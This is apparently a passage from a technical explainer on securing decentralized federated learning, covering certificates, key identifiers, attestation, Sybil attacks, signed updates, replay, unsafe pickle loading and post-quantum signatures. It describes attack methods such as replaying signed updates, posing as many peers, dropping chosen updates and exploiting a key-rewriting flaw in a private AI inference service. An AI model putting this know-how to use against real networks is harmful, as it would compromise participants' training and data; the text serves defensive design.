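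Short-lived certificates can make revocation unnecessary. Housley, Okubo and Mandel (2024), in *No Revocation Available for X.509 Public Key Certificates*, argue that revoking a certificate is pointless if it will expire before anyone could discover that its key was stolen, report the theft and spread the news. The authority can refuse to renew it instead. They define a marker that tells receivers to skip the revocation check for such certificates. If an authority puts this marker on a long-lived certificate by mistake, the only remedy is to revoke the authority itself, which affects all its members.

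Certificate lifetimes vary widely. P2PFL's example certificates last 500 days, though its guide warns against using them in real systems. Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans* gives a default lifetime of 90 days and an option of six. From 15 March 2029, industry rules will limit public certificates to 47 days. A consortium that runs a private certificate authority can set its own limit.

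Shorter certificate lifetimes mean more work for the authority. With one-year certificates, a network of 100 peers needs about two renewals a week. If peers renew six-day certificates every four days, the authority handles 25 renewals a day. It also has to be online much more often, and a peer that is offline for more than six days may have to enrol again.

Peers check certificates during the handshake, so expiry and revocation do not close connections that are already open. TLS also lets the answering peer issue a ticket that its partner can use to reconnect without showing a certificate. A ticket lasts up to seven days, but each new connection can provide another, so a peer could keep reconnecting long after its certificate has expired. Rescorla recommends limiting the total time a peer can reconnect this way. A network that issues six-day certificates but accepts an endless series of tickets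 loses most of the benefit of short certificate lifetimes.

### Identifiers made from public keys

libp2p, a set of networking tools for peer-to-peer applications, identifies peers without a certificate authority. libp2p describes a peer's identifier as a hash of its public key. To join, a peer only has to create a key pair and compute the hash.

libp2p also uses TLS 1.3 and requires both peers to identify themselves. Each peer sends a certificate that it has signed itself, using a key made for this purpose. The certificate also contains the peer's long-term public key. py-libp2p's *libp2p.security.tls package*, the documentation for a Python version, describes an additional signature over the certificate's own key. The peer makes this signature with its long-term private key, so an attacker cannot copy the long-term public key into another certificate and pass it off as genuine.

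When A connects to B over libp2p, A hashes the long-term public key it receives and compares the result with the identifier it meant to reach. If an interceptor substitutes another key, the hash will be different. This check needs no authority, directory or earlier contact, as long as A has the right identifier.

The check shows A that it has reached the holder of a particular key, but not that the holder is hospital B. If an attacker persuades A that the attacker's identifier belongs to the hospital, all the checks still succeed. B learns even less when A connects, because it wasn't expecting a particular identifier. Unless B keeps a list of members, it learns only that the connecting peer holds some key.

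### First contact

A peer without a list can store the first key it receives under a name and refuse any different key later. This approach, called trust on first use, protects A from an interceptor who appears after the first contact. If the interceptor was there from the start, A stores the interceptor's key as B's and will reject B's real key once the interceptor leaves.

Trust on first use suits networks with fixed neighbours, such as a ring, where each peer has only two first contacts. In the simulation of 10,000 peers by de Vos and colleagues, a typical peer would have received about 1,300 models after 100 rounds, around 1,200 of them from peers it had never heard from before. Storing keys would have offered almost no protection during those rounds.

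Peers can remove the uncertainty about first contact by comparing keys over another route. Their operators can meet, or read hashes of the keys to each other over the phone. If 100 peers may all talk to each other, this takes 4,950 comparisons, whereas a certificate authority would need 100 enrolments. A ring of 100 peers needs only 100 comparisons because it has 100 links. The operators could also rely on one person to collect and distribute everyone's identifiers, but that person would be an authority.

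Even with valid keys, peers may disagree about who is at the other end. Suppose a dishonest peer C convinces A that B's public key belongs to C. A then connects securely to B but records B's updates as C's. C cannot read or change the updates, but it gets the credit or blame for them. According to Rescorla, an optional field in the handshake can reduce this risk by tying the connection to an outside identity.

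In a network where no server vouches for peers, nobody can revoke a stolen key for its owner. Expiry dates do not limit a thief in py-libp2p either, because its certificates last 100 years on the grounds that they are temporary and self-signed. The owner can sign a message that withdraws the key, and other peers can safely believe it, because the key is unsafe to use even if the thief sent the message. But they can't trust a message that names a replacement key, since the thief could have signed that too. The owner has to return under a new identifier and convince every other peer of its identity again.

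### Keys on a shared ledger

A peer can register an identifier and a public key on a ledger, a record that many machines copy and extend under common rules. This makes it hard for anyone to change an old entry unnoticed. When other peers connect, they look up the current key and check that the peer holds the matching private key.

If someone steals the key, the owner can register a new one under the same identifier. The ledger usually requires a signature from the old key or from a recovery key. Requiring the recovery key is safer if the owner keeps it offline, because a thief could use the old key to register a replacement before the owner does.

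The World Wide Web Consortium has a standard for decentralized identifiers. Each identifier leads to a document that lists its owner's public keys. The document can be on a ledger, but the standard also allows other ways to store and find it.

A ledger makes it harder for an attacker to show A one key for B and another peer a different key. But it does not establish that whoever registered the name "Hospital B" works at that hospital. To check this, peers can use a verifiable credential, which is a signed statement about the owner of an identifier. For example, a health ministry could sign a credential stating that an identifier belongs to a licensed hospital. The hospital presents the credential when it connects, and other peers check that the ministry signed it and has not withdrawn it.

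For that claim, the ministry does the job of a certificate authority. Credentials still make the arrangement more flexible, because peers can accept statements from several issuers, and the organisation that runs the ledger need not be one of them. A ministry that certifies hospitals does not have to know anything about the training network.

Like a revocation list, a peer's copy of the ledger can become outdated while the peer is offline. The peer must download the latest entries before it can rely on the keys it finds. An attacker who controls all of its connections could hide the entry that replaced a stolen key.

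### Proof of the code a peer runs

An attacker who takes over an honest peer's machine can run malicious software that uses the peer's key. Remote attestation tries to detect this by having the peer's hardware sign a report about the running software, which other peers compare with what they expect.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats*, apply this to federated learning with a server. In their system, Sentinel, the server sends each client the current model and a new random challenge. The client trains the model while a recorder in a protected part of the processor tracks the order of the program's steps and its use of important values, such as the training data and gradients. The protected hardware then signs the result:

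$$\sigma_i = \mathrm{Sign}_{sk_i}\left(H(CF_i,\, CV_i,\, \delta_i,\, ch_i)\right)$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is client $i$'s signature, $sk_i$ is the private key in its protected hardware, and $H$ is a hash function. $CF_i$ is the record of the program's steps, $CV_i$ is the record of how it used the important values, $\delta_i$ is the update, and $ch_i$ is the challenge.

The server checks the signature and compares the records with a correct training run. If malicious code jumped to a different part of the program or changed a gradient outside the normal calculation, the records should not match, and the server excludes the update. The challenge prevents a client from reusing an old report. Zhang and colleagues tested Sentinel on Raspberry Pi computers and found that it added little runtime and memory use.

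Without a server, each peer would have to check its neighbours' reports. A peer with 24 neighbours would issue 24 challenges and check 24 sets of records each round. All the peers would also have to agree on the correct version of the program and learn of every change to it.

Sentinel makes the loaded dataset read-only before training starts. This can stop malicious code from changing the data during training, but it can't stop someone from mislabelling the images before the program loads them. The hardware's report that the correct program had trained on the loaded data would still be accurate.

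### Where attestation fails

A genuine report is of little use unless it is tied to the connection, because an interceptor could otherwise pass B's report to A with a different encryption key. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes a similar weakness in Venice, a service that gives users access to AI models on protected machines. The key for encrypting the model's answer travels outside the encrypted part of the request, and Venice's server rewrites it. An insider, or anyone who broke into that server, could insert their own key and read the answers. Four volunteer reviews, including Miller's, had missed the problem.

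Miller also examines two breaches at companies that run AI models on protected machines. At Phala, the breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. At NEAR AI, the protected machine was running the published software, but one flaw in that software left an administrative function without a password, and another let outside requests reach it. An attacker used these flaws to run malicious code between 6 and 8 November 2026. Volunteer auditors had noted the missing password in August, but did not realise that the function could run code or that outsiders could reach it.

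These companies use models to answer requests and don't train them with peers, but the same failures could affect a training network. Attestation lets a peer check which software its neighbour is running, but someone still has to examine that software for flaws, and peers have to reject machines that run with the protection switched off.

The reports are also trustworthy only if the hardware's signing key stays secret. In 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract such keys from current processors and sign false reports that verifiers would accept. Sentinel does not directly defend against physical attacks. This is a serious limitation when peers train together, because participants usually have physical access to their own machines.

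Withdrawing a stolen hardware key can be difficult. Housley and colleagues describe factory-installed certificates that never expire because the facts they contain, such as a device's model and serial number, do not change. If such a certificate carries the marker that switches off revocation checks, the authority has no way to tell peers about a stolen key, so the peers would have to keep their own list of devices to reject.

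### One attacker with many identities

An attacker can also mount a Sybil attack, joining under many identities without stealing a key. This undermines any defence that counts neighbours, such as the trimmed mean or ARGUS, because one attacker can pose as several neighbours.

Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), argues that without a trusted authority, one machine can always pose as several peers, except under unrealistic conditions. If a peer knows remote machines only through their messages, it can tell that two identities belong to different machines only when they do something together that one machine could not do alone. Douceur considers tests of communication speed, storage and computing power.

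In the computing test, a peer sends each newcomer a different random number $y$. The newcomer has to find values $x$ and $z$ for which the hash of $x$, $y$ and $z$ joined together ends in $n$ zero bits. The only known way is to try one value after another. Each additional zero bit doubles the expected work, but the peer can check the answer with a single hash.

Differences in computing power weaken this test. If the slowest honest peer is a phone that needs a minute to solve the puzzle, the time limit has to be at least a minute. An attacker with a computer 100 times as fast can solve 100 puzzles in that minute and gain 100 identities.

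The peer also has to test everyone at the same time. If newcomers can join on different days, an attacker can use one computer to solve a puzzle for each new identity in turn, with no limit on the number of identities. Storage tests are an exception, because a peer can keep asking for random parts of the data it told each newcomer to store. But the test works only if that data fills most of the newcomer's storage.

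### Vouching for newcomers

Testing every newcomer takes a lot of work, so peers might accept a newcomer once enough existing members vouch for it. If ten members are enough, ten dishonest members can vouch for any number of false identities. So can a single attacker with enough computing power to pass the test under ten identities.

Even an attacker with an ordinary machine can gain multiple identities if honest peers run their tests at different times. With 100 honest peers and ten vouchers required per identity, the attacker can present one identity to the first ten peers, a second to the next ten, and so on, ending up with ten identities that every peer accepts. In general, with $|C|$ honest peers and $q$ required vouchers, one attacker can gain $\lfloor |C|/q \rfloor$ identities, where the brackets mean rounding down.

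Holding several identities multiplies an attacker's influence. If a defence works when at most 20% of identities are malicious, and each attacker can gain ten identities, the defence can tolerate attackers on only about 2% of the machines.

Douceur concludes that peers without an authority would need nearly equal resources and would have to test all identities across the network at the same time. If they also accept newcomers that other peers vouch for, each newcomer must have more peers vouching for it than there are attackers. Douceur considers these conditions unrealistic for large systems. The conclusion holds even though the model favours the defenders by assuming that every message from an honest peer arrives and that attackers cannot block the network.

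The argument applies to strangers who know each other only through messages. If 20 hospitals train a model together, their staff can meet and confirm that each hospital has one identity. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* considers trusted certification the only approach that could eliminate Sybil attacks, but notes that Douceur gives no method for ensuring that each participant gets only one certificate. In practice, people have to check this manually or in person, which can be expensive and slow in a large network. The certifying authority also has to discover and revoke lost or stolen identities.

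Some designs depend on an authority less visibly. Douceur describes a storage system that computed part of a machine's identity from its network address, and so relied on the organisation that allocates addresses. Keys built into hardware similarly depend on the manufacturer. With attestation, a network could allow one identity per chip, so an attacker would have to buy a chip for each identity. This limit fails if the manufacturer issues extra keys or if an attacker extracts keys from chips that honest people own.

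### Making identities expensive

For each identity, an open network can require a fee, the solution to a new puzzle every day, or a deposit that the peer loses if others catch it cheating. These requirements do not prevent Sybil attacks, but the attacker must spend more money or computation as it adds identities. Douceur cautions that a well-resourced attacker can still do substantial harm despite puzzles, especially if controlling a small part of the system is enough.

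An attacker can need very few identities to plant a backdoor. In the simulation by Yar and colleagues, three of 60 peers were enough. If every identity had cost the same, the attacker would have paid only three times as much as an honest participant. A fee high enough to deter this attacker would also exclude many honest peers.

A network that requires deposits also needs a reliable way to decide who has cheated. A filter can wrongly flag a hospital with unusual patients as an attacker, and that hospital would then lose its deposit as well as its influence on the model.

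## How does signing an update work, and what must the receiver check?

Mutual TLS protects an update on a single connection, but an update may cross several. Suppose peer A cannot reach peer C directly, so it sends its update through peer B. B decrypts the update it receives from A and encrypts it again for its separate connection to C, so B can change any parameter in between. TLS lets C verify only that the message came from B.

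If A signs the update before sending it, the signature stays with the update on every connection. C checks it with A's public key, and the check fails if B has changed anything. This works even if B stores the update and passes it on a week later.

*A Security-Friendly Privacy Solution for Federated Learning* (Karakoç, Karaçay and colleagues, 2022) adds signatures to an earlier design in which clients pass updates through other clients, so that the server cannot tell whose update it has received. In the earlier design, a client along the way could alter someone else's update unnoticed. Signatures prevent this, but a client can still drop an update, so the server waits only for a minimum number of valid updates.

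### Signatures and message authentication codes

A could instead attach a message authentication code for C, but only if A and C share a secret key. A network of 100 peers would need 4,950 such keys, one for each pair of peers, while signatures would need only 100 key pairs, one per peer. A can also send the same signature to every receiver of an update, but would have to compute a different code for each.

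A code also can't prove to other peers who sent an update. Suppose C receives a harmful update with a valid code and reports A. C has the same secret key as A, so C could have invented the update and computed the code itself. If A had signed the update, C could show the signature to the other peers, and they could check that it was made with A's private key. Peers that exclude neighbours for bad updates, as in ARGUS, could use this as evidence. However, C would have to show them A's update, including any traces of A's training data in it.

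### What the sender signs

A signature covers a sequence of bytes, so A must first serialise the update, or write it out in a fixed form. The peers must agree on the order of the parameters, the number format and the order of the bytes within each number. In a common two-byte format, for example, 1.0 is stored as the bytes 3C and 00. A machine that reads them in the opposite order gets about 0.0000036.

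A then adds a header with its own identity, the training run, the round number, the version of the model that the update builds on, and the update's length. It hashes the header and the update together and signs the hash:

$$h = H(\text{header} \parallel U), \qquad \sigma = \mathrm{Sign}_{sk_A}(h)$$

Here $U$ is the serialised update, $\parallel$ joins two sequences of bytes, $H$ is a hash function such as SHA-256, $sk_A$ is A's private key and $\sigma$ is the signature. A sends the header, the update and the signature. The receiver recomputes the hash from the bytes that arrived and checks the signature against it.

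*Communication-Efficient Private Federated Reinforcement Learning with Post-Quantum Authentication for Vehicular Networks* (Salehi, Aras and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar format for vehicles that learn to choose routes, with a roadside unit as the server. The header identifies the sender, the vehicle, the round, the signature method and the direction of the message. The direction matters because both sides send models, and nobody should be able to pass off the roadside unit's model as a vehicle's.

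The fields need clear boundaries. If A wrote the run and round numbers one after the other, round 23 of run 1 and round 3 of run 12 would both become "123", and one signature would be valid for both. Fixed field lengths prevent this.

An update still needs the header even with a stronger signature method. According to *Domain Specific Post Quantum Signatures for Blockchains* (2026), a blockchain that uses the ML-DSA signature method must include the chain's identifier, the software version and the signer's role in the signed message, because ML-DSA does not supply this context itself.

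The model version matters most when A sends a gradient or a difference instead of complete parameters. Suppose A changes a parameter from 1.0 to 1.2 and sends only the difference, 0.2. A receiver that adds this to an older value of 0.7 gets 0.9 instead of 1.2. The header can include the hash of the model A started from, which the receiver compares with the hash of its own copy.

### The receiver's checks

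The receiver should carry out the checks in this order:

| Check | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| Certificate | An attacker signing with their own key in A's name |
| Signature | Forged or altered updates |
| Run and round | Replay, and the use of an update in the wrong training run |
| Size and format | Exhausted memory, models of the wrong shape and invalid numbers |
| Loading in a safe format | Hidden code running on the receiver's machine |

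The certificate ties the public key to A's identity. *PQ-FLCom* (Castiglione, Loia and colleagues, 2026) describes a signing system for industrial federated learning in which each client sends its public key with its update. The paper assumes that the server already has the genuine keys. An attacker could deceive a receiver that trusted any enclosed key by replacing the update, the signature and the key together. The receiver can also check whether the certificate has expired or been revoked with every update, not only during the handshake.

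To check the signature, the receiver should hash exactly the bytes that arrived. In Castiglione and colleagues' algorithm, the server instead serialises the received model again and hashes the result. A small difference in software can change the bytes and make a genuine signature fail. The algorithm also suggests that the server has to load the model before it knows who sent it.

Run identifiers keep an update signed for one training run from being accepted in another. A hospital might use the same key in two runs, one for X-rays of adults and one for X-rays of children. If both models have the same shape, an attacker could take the hospital's signed update for round 12 of one run and deliver it in round 12 of the other. The identifier has to be unique, such as a long random number, because someone restarting the training may reuse a name like "run 1".

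None of these checks can show that a validly signed update is harmless.

### Replay

In a replay, an attacker sends an old update that A signed. Suppose every peer in a ring had the value 0.2 for a parameter in round 3 and has 1.0 in round 90. In round 90, the attacker delivers A's update from round 3 in place of the current one. With the weights from the first section, A's neighbour B computes 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.25 × 1.0 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.8 instead of 1.0. TLS stops an outsider from replaying recorded traffic, but a peer that relays updates has the signed update and can resend it over a new connection.

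When peers train in rounds, B can reject updates from other rounds and accept only one update per sender in each round. In gossip learning, where peers may not share a round number, each sender can number its updates, and B accepts only numbers higher than the last one it accepted from that sender. B has to save that number, or it will accept old updates again after a restart.

*PPT* (2021), a training protocol for peer-to-peer networks, uses timestamps instead. Each peer signs its message together with the current time, and the next peer checks both. This requires reasonably accurate clocks, and an attacker can still replay a message until the receiver considers it too old.

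In Karakoç and colleagues' scheme, each client uses a new key pair in every round. The server signs the client's new public key and the round number with a partially blind signature, so it doesn't see the key when signing. It later accepts any update signed with an approved key, unless the key has already been used in that round. This lets it reject repeated updates without learning who sent them. Clients must check that the server uses the same signing key for everyone, because otherwise it could give each client a recognisable signature. *BlocksecRT-DETR* (2026), a system for vehicles, also rejects a second update from the same sender in a round. In that system, several roadside units check the signatures separately, using one public key for the whole group.

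PQ-FLCom signs only the model, so the tested version would accept a replayed update. Castiglione and colleagues did not test replay attacks, but they suggest adding round numbers, client identifiers, timestamps or random values to the signed data.

A current round number does not guarantee that the contents are new, because a peer can put an old model under a new header and sign it. Taherpour and Wang (2026) call such peers lazy in *Secure Decentralized Federated Learning via Gossip and Virtual Voting*. In their scheme, a receiver rejects a model almost identical to its own from the previous round. The similarity threshold must be set carefully, because honest peers' models also change very little towards the end of training.

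### Loading an update safely

The receiver needs a size limit before it starts downloading, because it must receive and hash the data to check the signature. If the sender has compressed the file, the limit should also cover its unpacked size, because a small file can expand to fill the receiver's memory.

The receiver then checks that the update's parameters match its own model's in number and arrangement, and looks for invalid values such as NaN ("not a number"), which software often uses for the result of an impossible calculation. The average of 1.0, 0.9 and NaN is NaN, so a single NaN destroys that parameter at the receiving peer and, a round later, at its neighbours. A valid signature doesn't rule this out, because an honest peer can send NaN by accident if its training goes wrong.

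The receiver must check the signature before loading the file, because some file formats can contain instructions as well as numbers. Python's pickle format, which the machine-learning library PyTorch has long used to save models, can make a program call functions while it loads a file. Loading an untrusted file in such a format is known as unsafe deserialization. An attacker who gets a peer to load a malicious file may be able to run code on the peer's machine and steal its private key, which does far more damage than a false parameter.

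Checking the signature is not enough on its own, because someone may have taken over the sender's machine and signed a malicious file with the sender's key. Peers should also use a format such as safetensors, which holds only numbers and a description of their layout. By default, recent versions of PyTorch restrict what a pickle file can run when it is loaded.

### A test with altered updates

Castiglione and colleagues simulated an attacker who alters updates sent between clients and a server. In one experiment, ten clients held photographs from CIFAR-10, and five of them took part in each of 30 rounds. The attacker added random noise to the parameters. Average accuracy over the rounds was 93.1% without an attack, 60.6% when the attacker altered about 30% of the updates, and 27.3% when all of them were altered.

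In a stronger attack, tested on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 200 classes, the attacker reversed the sign of the parameters and multiplied them by five. With 30% of clients affected and no signatures, the model reached 0.31% accuracy after 100 rounds, which is no better than guessing. With signatures, the server discarded the altered updates, and accuracy reached 74.65%, about the same as without an attack.

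The attacker had no private keys and changed the updates after the clients had signed them, so every altered update had to fail the signature check. The experiment does show that training can succeed on the remaining updates, but if the attacker had altered every update, the server would have had none to average.

### The cost for a large model

A model with one billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 2 GB. A signature adds almost nothing to this:

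| Data | Size | Share of the update |
|---|---|---|
| Update | 2,000,000,000 bytes | 100% |
| SHA-256 hash | 32 bytes | 0.0000016% |
| Ed25519 signature | 64 bytes | 0.0000032% |
| ML-DSA-44 signature | 2,420 bytes | 0.00012% |

Ed25519 is a widely used signature method, and ML-DSA-44 is a newer one designed to resist quantum computers. At 100 megabits per second, a 2-gigabyte update takes 160 seconds to send, and the ML-DSA-44 signature, the larger of the two, takes 0.0002 seconds.

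Most of the computing time goes into hashing, because the hash function processes all 2 GB, while the signature method processes only the short hash. In measurements by Castiglione and colleagues, clients took 0.09 seconds to sign ResNet18, an image model with about 11 million parameters, or roughly 45 MB. Signing a short hash with the same method, ML-DSA-87, took less than 0.003 seconds. If serialising and hashing the model account for the rest, the clients processed about 500 MB per second, and 2 GB would take roughly four seconds. The clients used SHA3-512 for hashing, and SHA-256 may be faster or slower depending on the processor.

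The server took much longer to check the signature, 4.79 seconds on average, although the signature calculation itself needs only about 0.001 seconds. Castiglione and colleagues attribute most of this time to serialising the loaded model (converting it back into bytes) and hashing it. The server processed only about 9 MB per second, and at that rate would need more than three and a half minutes for 2 GB. Serialising is more likely than hashing to be the slow step, since the clients hashed a model of the same size in a fraction of a second. A receiver that hashes the bytes as they arrive does not need to serialise the model again.

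Hashing need not be the bottleneck, even for a peer with 24 neighbours. Such a peer would have to hash 48 GB per round, which takes about a minute and a half at 500 MB per second, but downloading that much at 100 megabits per second takes more than an hour.

### Sending an update in chunks

If A signs one hash of the whole update, B cannot verify any of it until all 2 GB have arrived. If one byte has been altered, B must discard the whole download because it cannot tell which byte is wrong.

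A can instead divide the update into 500 chunks of 4 MB, hash each one, and put the list of hashes, which takes up 16,000 bytes, in the header before signing it. B receives the header first and can check the certificate, signature, run, round and announced size before downloading any of the model. As each chunk arrives, B hashes it and compares the result with the list. If a chunk doesn't match, B requests only that chunk again. If the connection breaks after 300 chunks, B can continue with the next one or fetch the remaining chunks from another peer.

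For larger files, A can arrange the hashes in a tree. It hashes them in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one hash is left, which it signs. To check one of 500 chunks, B needs at most nine other hashes from the tree, or 288 bytes, instead of the full list.

Salehi and colleagues also divide messages into chunks, of 1,200 bytes each, but protect these only with a CRC-32 checksum. This detects accidental errors in radio transmission, but an attacker who changes a chunk can compute a matching checksum. The roadside unit detects the change only when it reassembles the message and checks the signature, and it then has to reject the whole message.

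### Compression and averaging

A signature is valid only for the exact bytes that A signed. If B rounds A's parameters to save space before forwarding them, the hash changes and C has to reject the update, even though B meant no harm. A should therefore compress the parameters before signing them. Salehi and colleagues do this by reducing each parameter to one bit. The vehicle signs the packed bits, and the roadside unit checks the signature before it reconstructs approximate parameters.

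Averaged updates are harder to verify. Suppose B receives 2.4 from A and 3.0 from C and averages them to 2.7. Neither A's nor C's signature covers 2.7. B can sign the result, but this proves only that B sent it, not that B calculated it correctly or used both values. B could forward the original updates as proof, but with 24 neighbours and a 2 GB model, that would be 48 GB. In ordinary decentralized learning, peers exchange models that they have already mixed with others, so a signature identifies only the last peer to mix the model, not what went into it.

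Some special signatures can be combined to authenticate the sum of several updates. In *Verifiability and Privacy in Federated Learning through Context-Hiding Multi-Key Homomorphic Authenticators* (2025), each client attaches such a signature, called an authenticator, to its masked update. An aggregator adds the updates and combines their authenticators into one that matches the sum. This still requires one party, usually the server, to add everyone's updates.

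*Biscotti* (2018), an early system for peer-to-peer learning, uses commitments, which are short values that fix an update without revealing it. An update counts only after enough other peers have checked and signed it. A group of aggregating peers then computes the sum from secret shares, and no member sees an individual update if at least half of the group is honest. Anyone can check the sum against the combined commitments.

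In PPT, peers pass a running total of their updates from one to the next. The first peer hides its update by adding a secret number, and each later peer adds its own update to the total. Every peer signs the encrypted total before passing it on. The signature lets the receiver check who sent the total, but not whether that peer added its update correctly.

### Forwarding signed models between peers

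Taherpour and Wang's system, gspDAG-FL, avoids the averaging problem because peers forward each other's models unchanged and average them only at the end of a round. Each peer signs a record of its identity, the round and a hash of its model. A peer that forwards a model also signs a proof that identifies the sender, the receiver, the round and the model's hash. If the receiver accepts the model, it signs the same information.

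Peers send these records, without the models, to a group of full nodes, which are peers that also reconstruct how each model spread and decide which models have a valid origin. More than two thirds of the full nodes must confirm a model. In the default network of 15 peers, six are full nodes, five of them must agree, and the guarantee holds if at most one full node is dishonest. Each peer then averages the confirmed models it has received. If a peer signs two different models for the same round, the full nodes exclude both.

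This makes origins easy to check, but each peer has to download a lot of data. Each of the 15 peers needs 11 confirmed models, including its own, before it can average them. If each model is 2 GB, a peer has to download at least 20 GB per round. In a network of 100 peers, each would need 67 models and have to download at least 132 GB.

Taherpour and Wang tested the system with handwritten digits and a language task. In the default network, about 15% of peers were malicious and 10% were lazy. The system detected about 96% of bad updates and wrongly rejected fewer than 0.4% of good ones. With 50 peers, accuracy on the digits was 98.4%, compared with 95.4% for AD-PSGD, a method that averages updates without such checks. The bad updates in these tests came from peers with valid keys, so the results are mostly due to the filters that examine the models' contents. The signatures ensure that a rejected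 model counts against the peer that signed it.

### Quantum-resistant signatures

Ed25519 and ECDSA, another common signature method, rely on a mathematical problem about elliptic curves that a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could solve, allowing it to work out the private key from the public key. The US standards institute NIST has therefore standardised ML-DSA, which relies on problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), and SLH-DSA, which relies only on hash functions. It has also selected Falcon for standardisation.

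Salehi and colleagues measured these methods on a desktop computer with messages of 4,096 bytes:

| Method | Public key | Signature | Signing time | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA P-256 | 65 bytes | 71 bytes | 0.05 ms | 0.08 ms |
| ML-DSA-44 | 1,312 bytes | 2,420 bytes | 0.11 ms | 0.05 ms |
| Falcon-512 | 897 bytes | 655 bytes | 0.21 ms | 0.06 ms |
| SLH-DSA-SHA2-128f | 32 bytes | 17,088 bytes | 23.08 ms | 1.41 ms |

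The ECDSA and Falcon signature sizes are averages. ML-DSA-44 was about half as fast as ECDSA at signing but faster at checking. Castiglione and colleagues found that ML-DSA-87, a stronger version with 4,627-byte signatures, took 58 times as long as ECDSA to sign, though still less than 3 milliseconds.

Signature size matters more when updates are small. The vehicles' model has only 29,653 parameters. With full-precision parameters, the signed update was between 112 and 128 KB, and about 30% of attempts to send it succeeded whichever of the three quantum-resistant methods the vehicles used. With one bit per parameter, the results differed:

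| Method | Signed one-bit update | Successful attempts | Delivered after retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-512 | 6.89 KB | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| ML-DSA-44 | 8.65 KB | 97.0% | 99.8% |
| SLH-DSA-SHA2-128f | 23.34 KB | 48.2% | 93.1% |

The signature made up nearly three quarters of the SLH-DSA message. The vehicles were moving past the roadside unit, so a longer message was more likely to be cut off. Each setting had only one simulation run of 30 rounds, so the small gap between Falcon and ML-DSA is unreliable.

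Signatures add more delay on slow links. Castiglione and colleagues estimate that ML-DSA-87 signatures for ten clients and a server add 0.04 seconds per round at 10 megabits per second, but almost four seconds at 0.1 megabits per second.

Larger signatures also add more traffic in systems that exchange many small signed records. In gspDAG-FL with 100 peers and 40 full nodes, every peer sends a signed record to every full node at each forwarding step, or about 4,000 records per step. Over a round's minimum of 66 steps, Ed25519 signatures add up to about 17 MB across the network, while ML-DSA-44 signatures would add up to about 640 MB. This is little compared with 2 GB models, but it could exceed the size of the models in a network that trains smaller ones.

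On phones, computing time and battery use may matter more than size. *Efficient Full-Stack Private Federated Deep Learning with Post-Quantum Security* (2025) uses Dilithium, on which NIST based ML-DSA, and does part of the signing work in advance. This is practical because training takes only hundreds of rounds, so a phone can prepare for all its signatures. *PQS-BFL* (2025) uses ML-DSA in blockchain-based federated learning.

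### Findings about these methods in 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice-based cryptography, reporting results found by an internal version of its Claude model. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that one of them describes new ways for a quantum computer to attack ML-DSA and the related encryption standard ML-KEM. Such an attack would need many times more operations than there are atoms in the universe, so it does not threaten ML-DSA in practice. The other three papers support the security of lattice methods.

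The outlook for Ed25519 is less certain. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet. *Anthropic, OpenAI Confirm Cryptography Risk* (Alspach, 2026) reports that the companies did not name the affected methods, but said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies are keeping their methods secret and will switch their own systems by mid-2027.

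AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic and OpenAI findings on elliptic curve encryption alarm NSA* (2026) summarises a New York Times report of a weakness in elliptic-curve cryptography, the family that includes Ed25519 and ECDSA. The report relies on unnamed sources, and AIAIAI.FYI labels the story a rumour. Ed25519 and ECDSA use different curves, so a weakness in one may not affect the other.

Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announces that from 15 March 2027, Chrome will no longer trust certificate authority keys that use ECDSA P-256. It does not mention Ed25519, but it recommends a key agreement method that combines ML-KEM with X25519, which uses essentially the same curve. ML-KEM should protect the combination even if X25519 fails, so the recommendation is not evidence that the curve is safe.

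Someone who could forge Ed25519 signatures during training could send updates in any peer's name. If forgery became possible only after training had ended, it could not change updates that peers had already averaged. But old signatures would no longer be reliable evidence of who sent an update, since anyone might have forged them.

A new network with large models has little reason to accept this risk just to save about 2 KB per update. Peers that don't want to depend on a single method can require both an Ed25519 and an ML-DSA-44 signature, which together take 2,484 bytes. An attacker then has to forge both, if receivers reject updates with only one.

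The certificate authority has to change its signature method too. If it still signs certificates with a method an attacker can break, the attacker can forge a certificate that ties A's name to the attacker's own ML-DSA key. Updates signed with that key would pass both the certificate check and the signature check.

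## What can an attacker still do when every update is encrypted and signed?

Encryption and signatures stop an attacker on a link from reading an update or changing it unnoticed. The attacker can still delay or drop messages and see which peers exchange data, how much they send and when. Malicious members can do more, because their own messages pass every check. They can crowd honest peers out of a victim's list of contacts, or sign different updates for different neighbours.

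### Late and missing updates

When peers train in rounds, an attacker can usually suppress an update by delaying it. If the attacker holds back peer A's update until the round is over, peer B discards it despite its valid signature, because B rejects updates from earlier rounds to prevent replay. B could wait for late updates, but then the attacker could stall the training.

A missing update also gives the remaining ones more weight. In the ring from the first section, B gives each neighbour's update a weight of 25%. If A's update is missing and B averages only the neighbours' updates that arrived, the other neighbour's weight rises to 50%. This helps an attacker who controls that neighbour, much as crashed peers strengthened backdoors in the simulations by Yar and colleagues. If B instead uses its own model in place of the missing one, the other neighbour's weight stays at 25%, but B learns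 less from others in that round.

B can notice that an expected update has not arrived. If ordinary faults lose 2% of messages, independently of each other, five losses in a row from one neighbour happen by chance about three times in a billion. But B cannot tell whether someone is blocking the link, A's machine has failed or A has stopped sending. Signed receipts do not let B distinguish these cases, since an attacker can drop the receipts too.

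### Dropping updates from chosen clients

Severi and colleagues measured the effect of dropped updates in federated learning with a server. In one task, 60 clients trained a model to sort articles into 14 categories. Each client had 1,000 articles, but only 15 clients had examples of the category the attacker wanted the model to get wrong. The server picked ten clients at random in each of 300 rounds.

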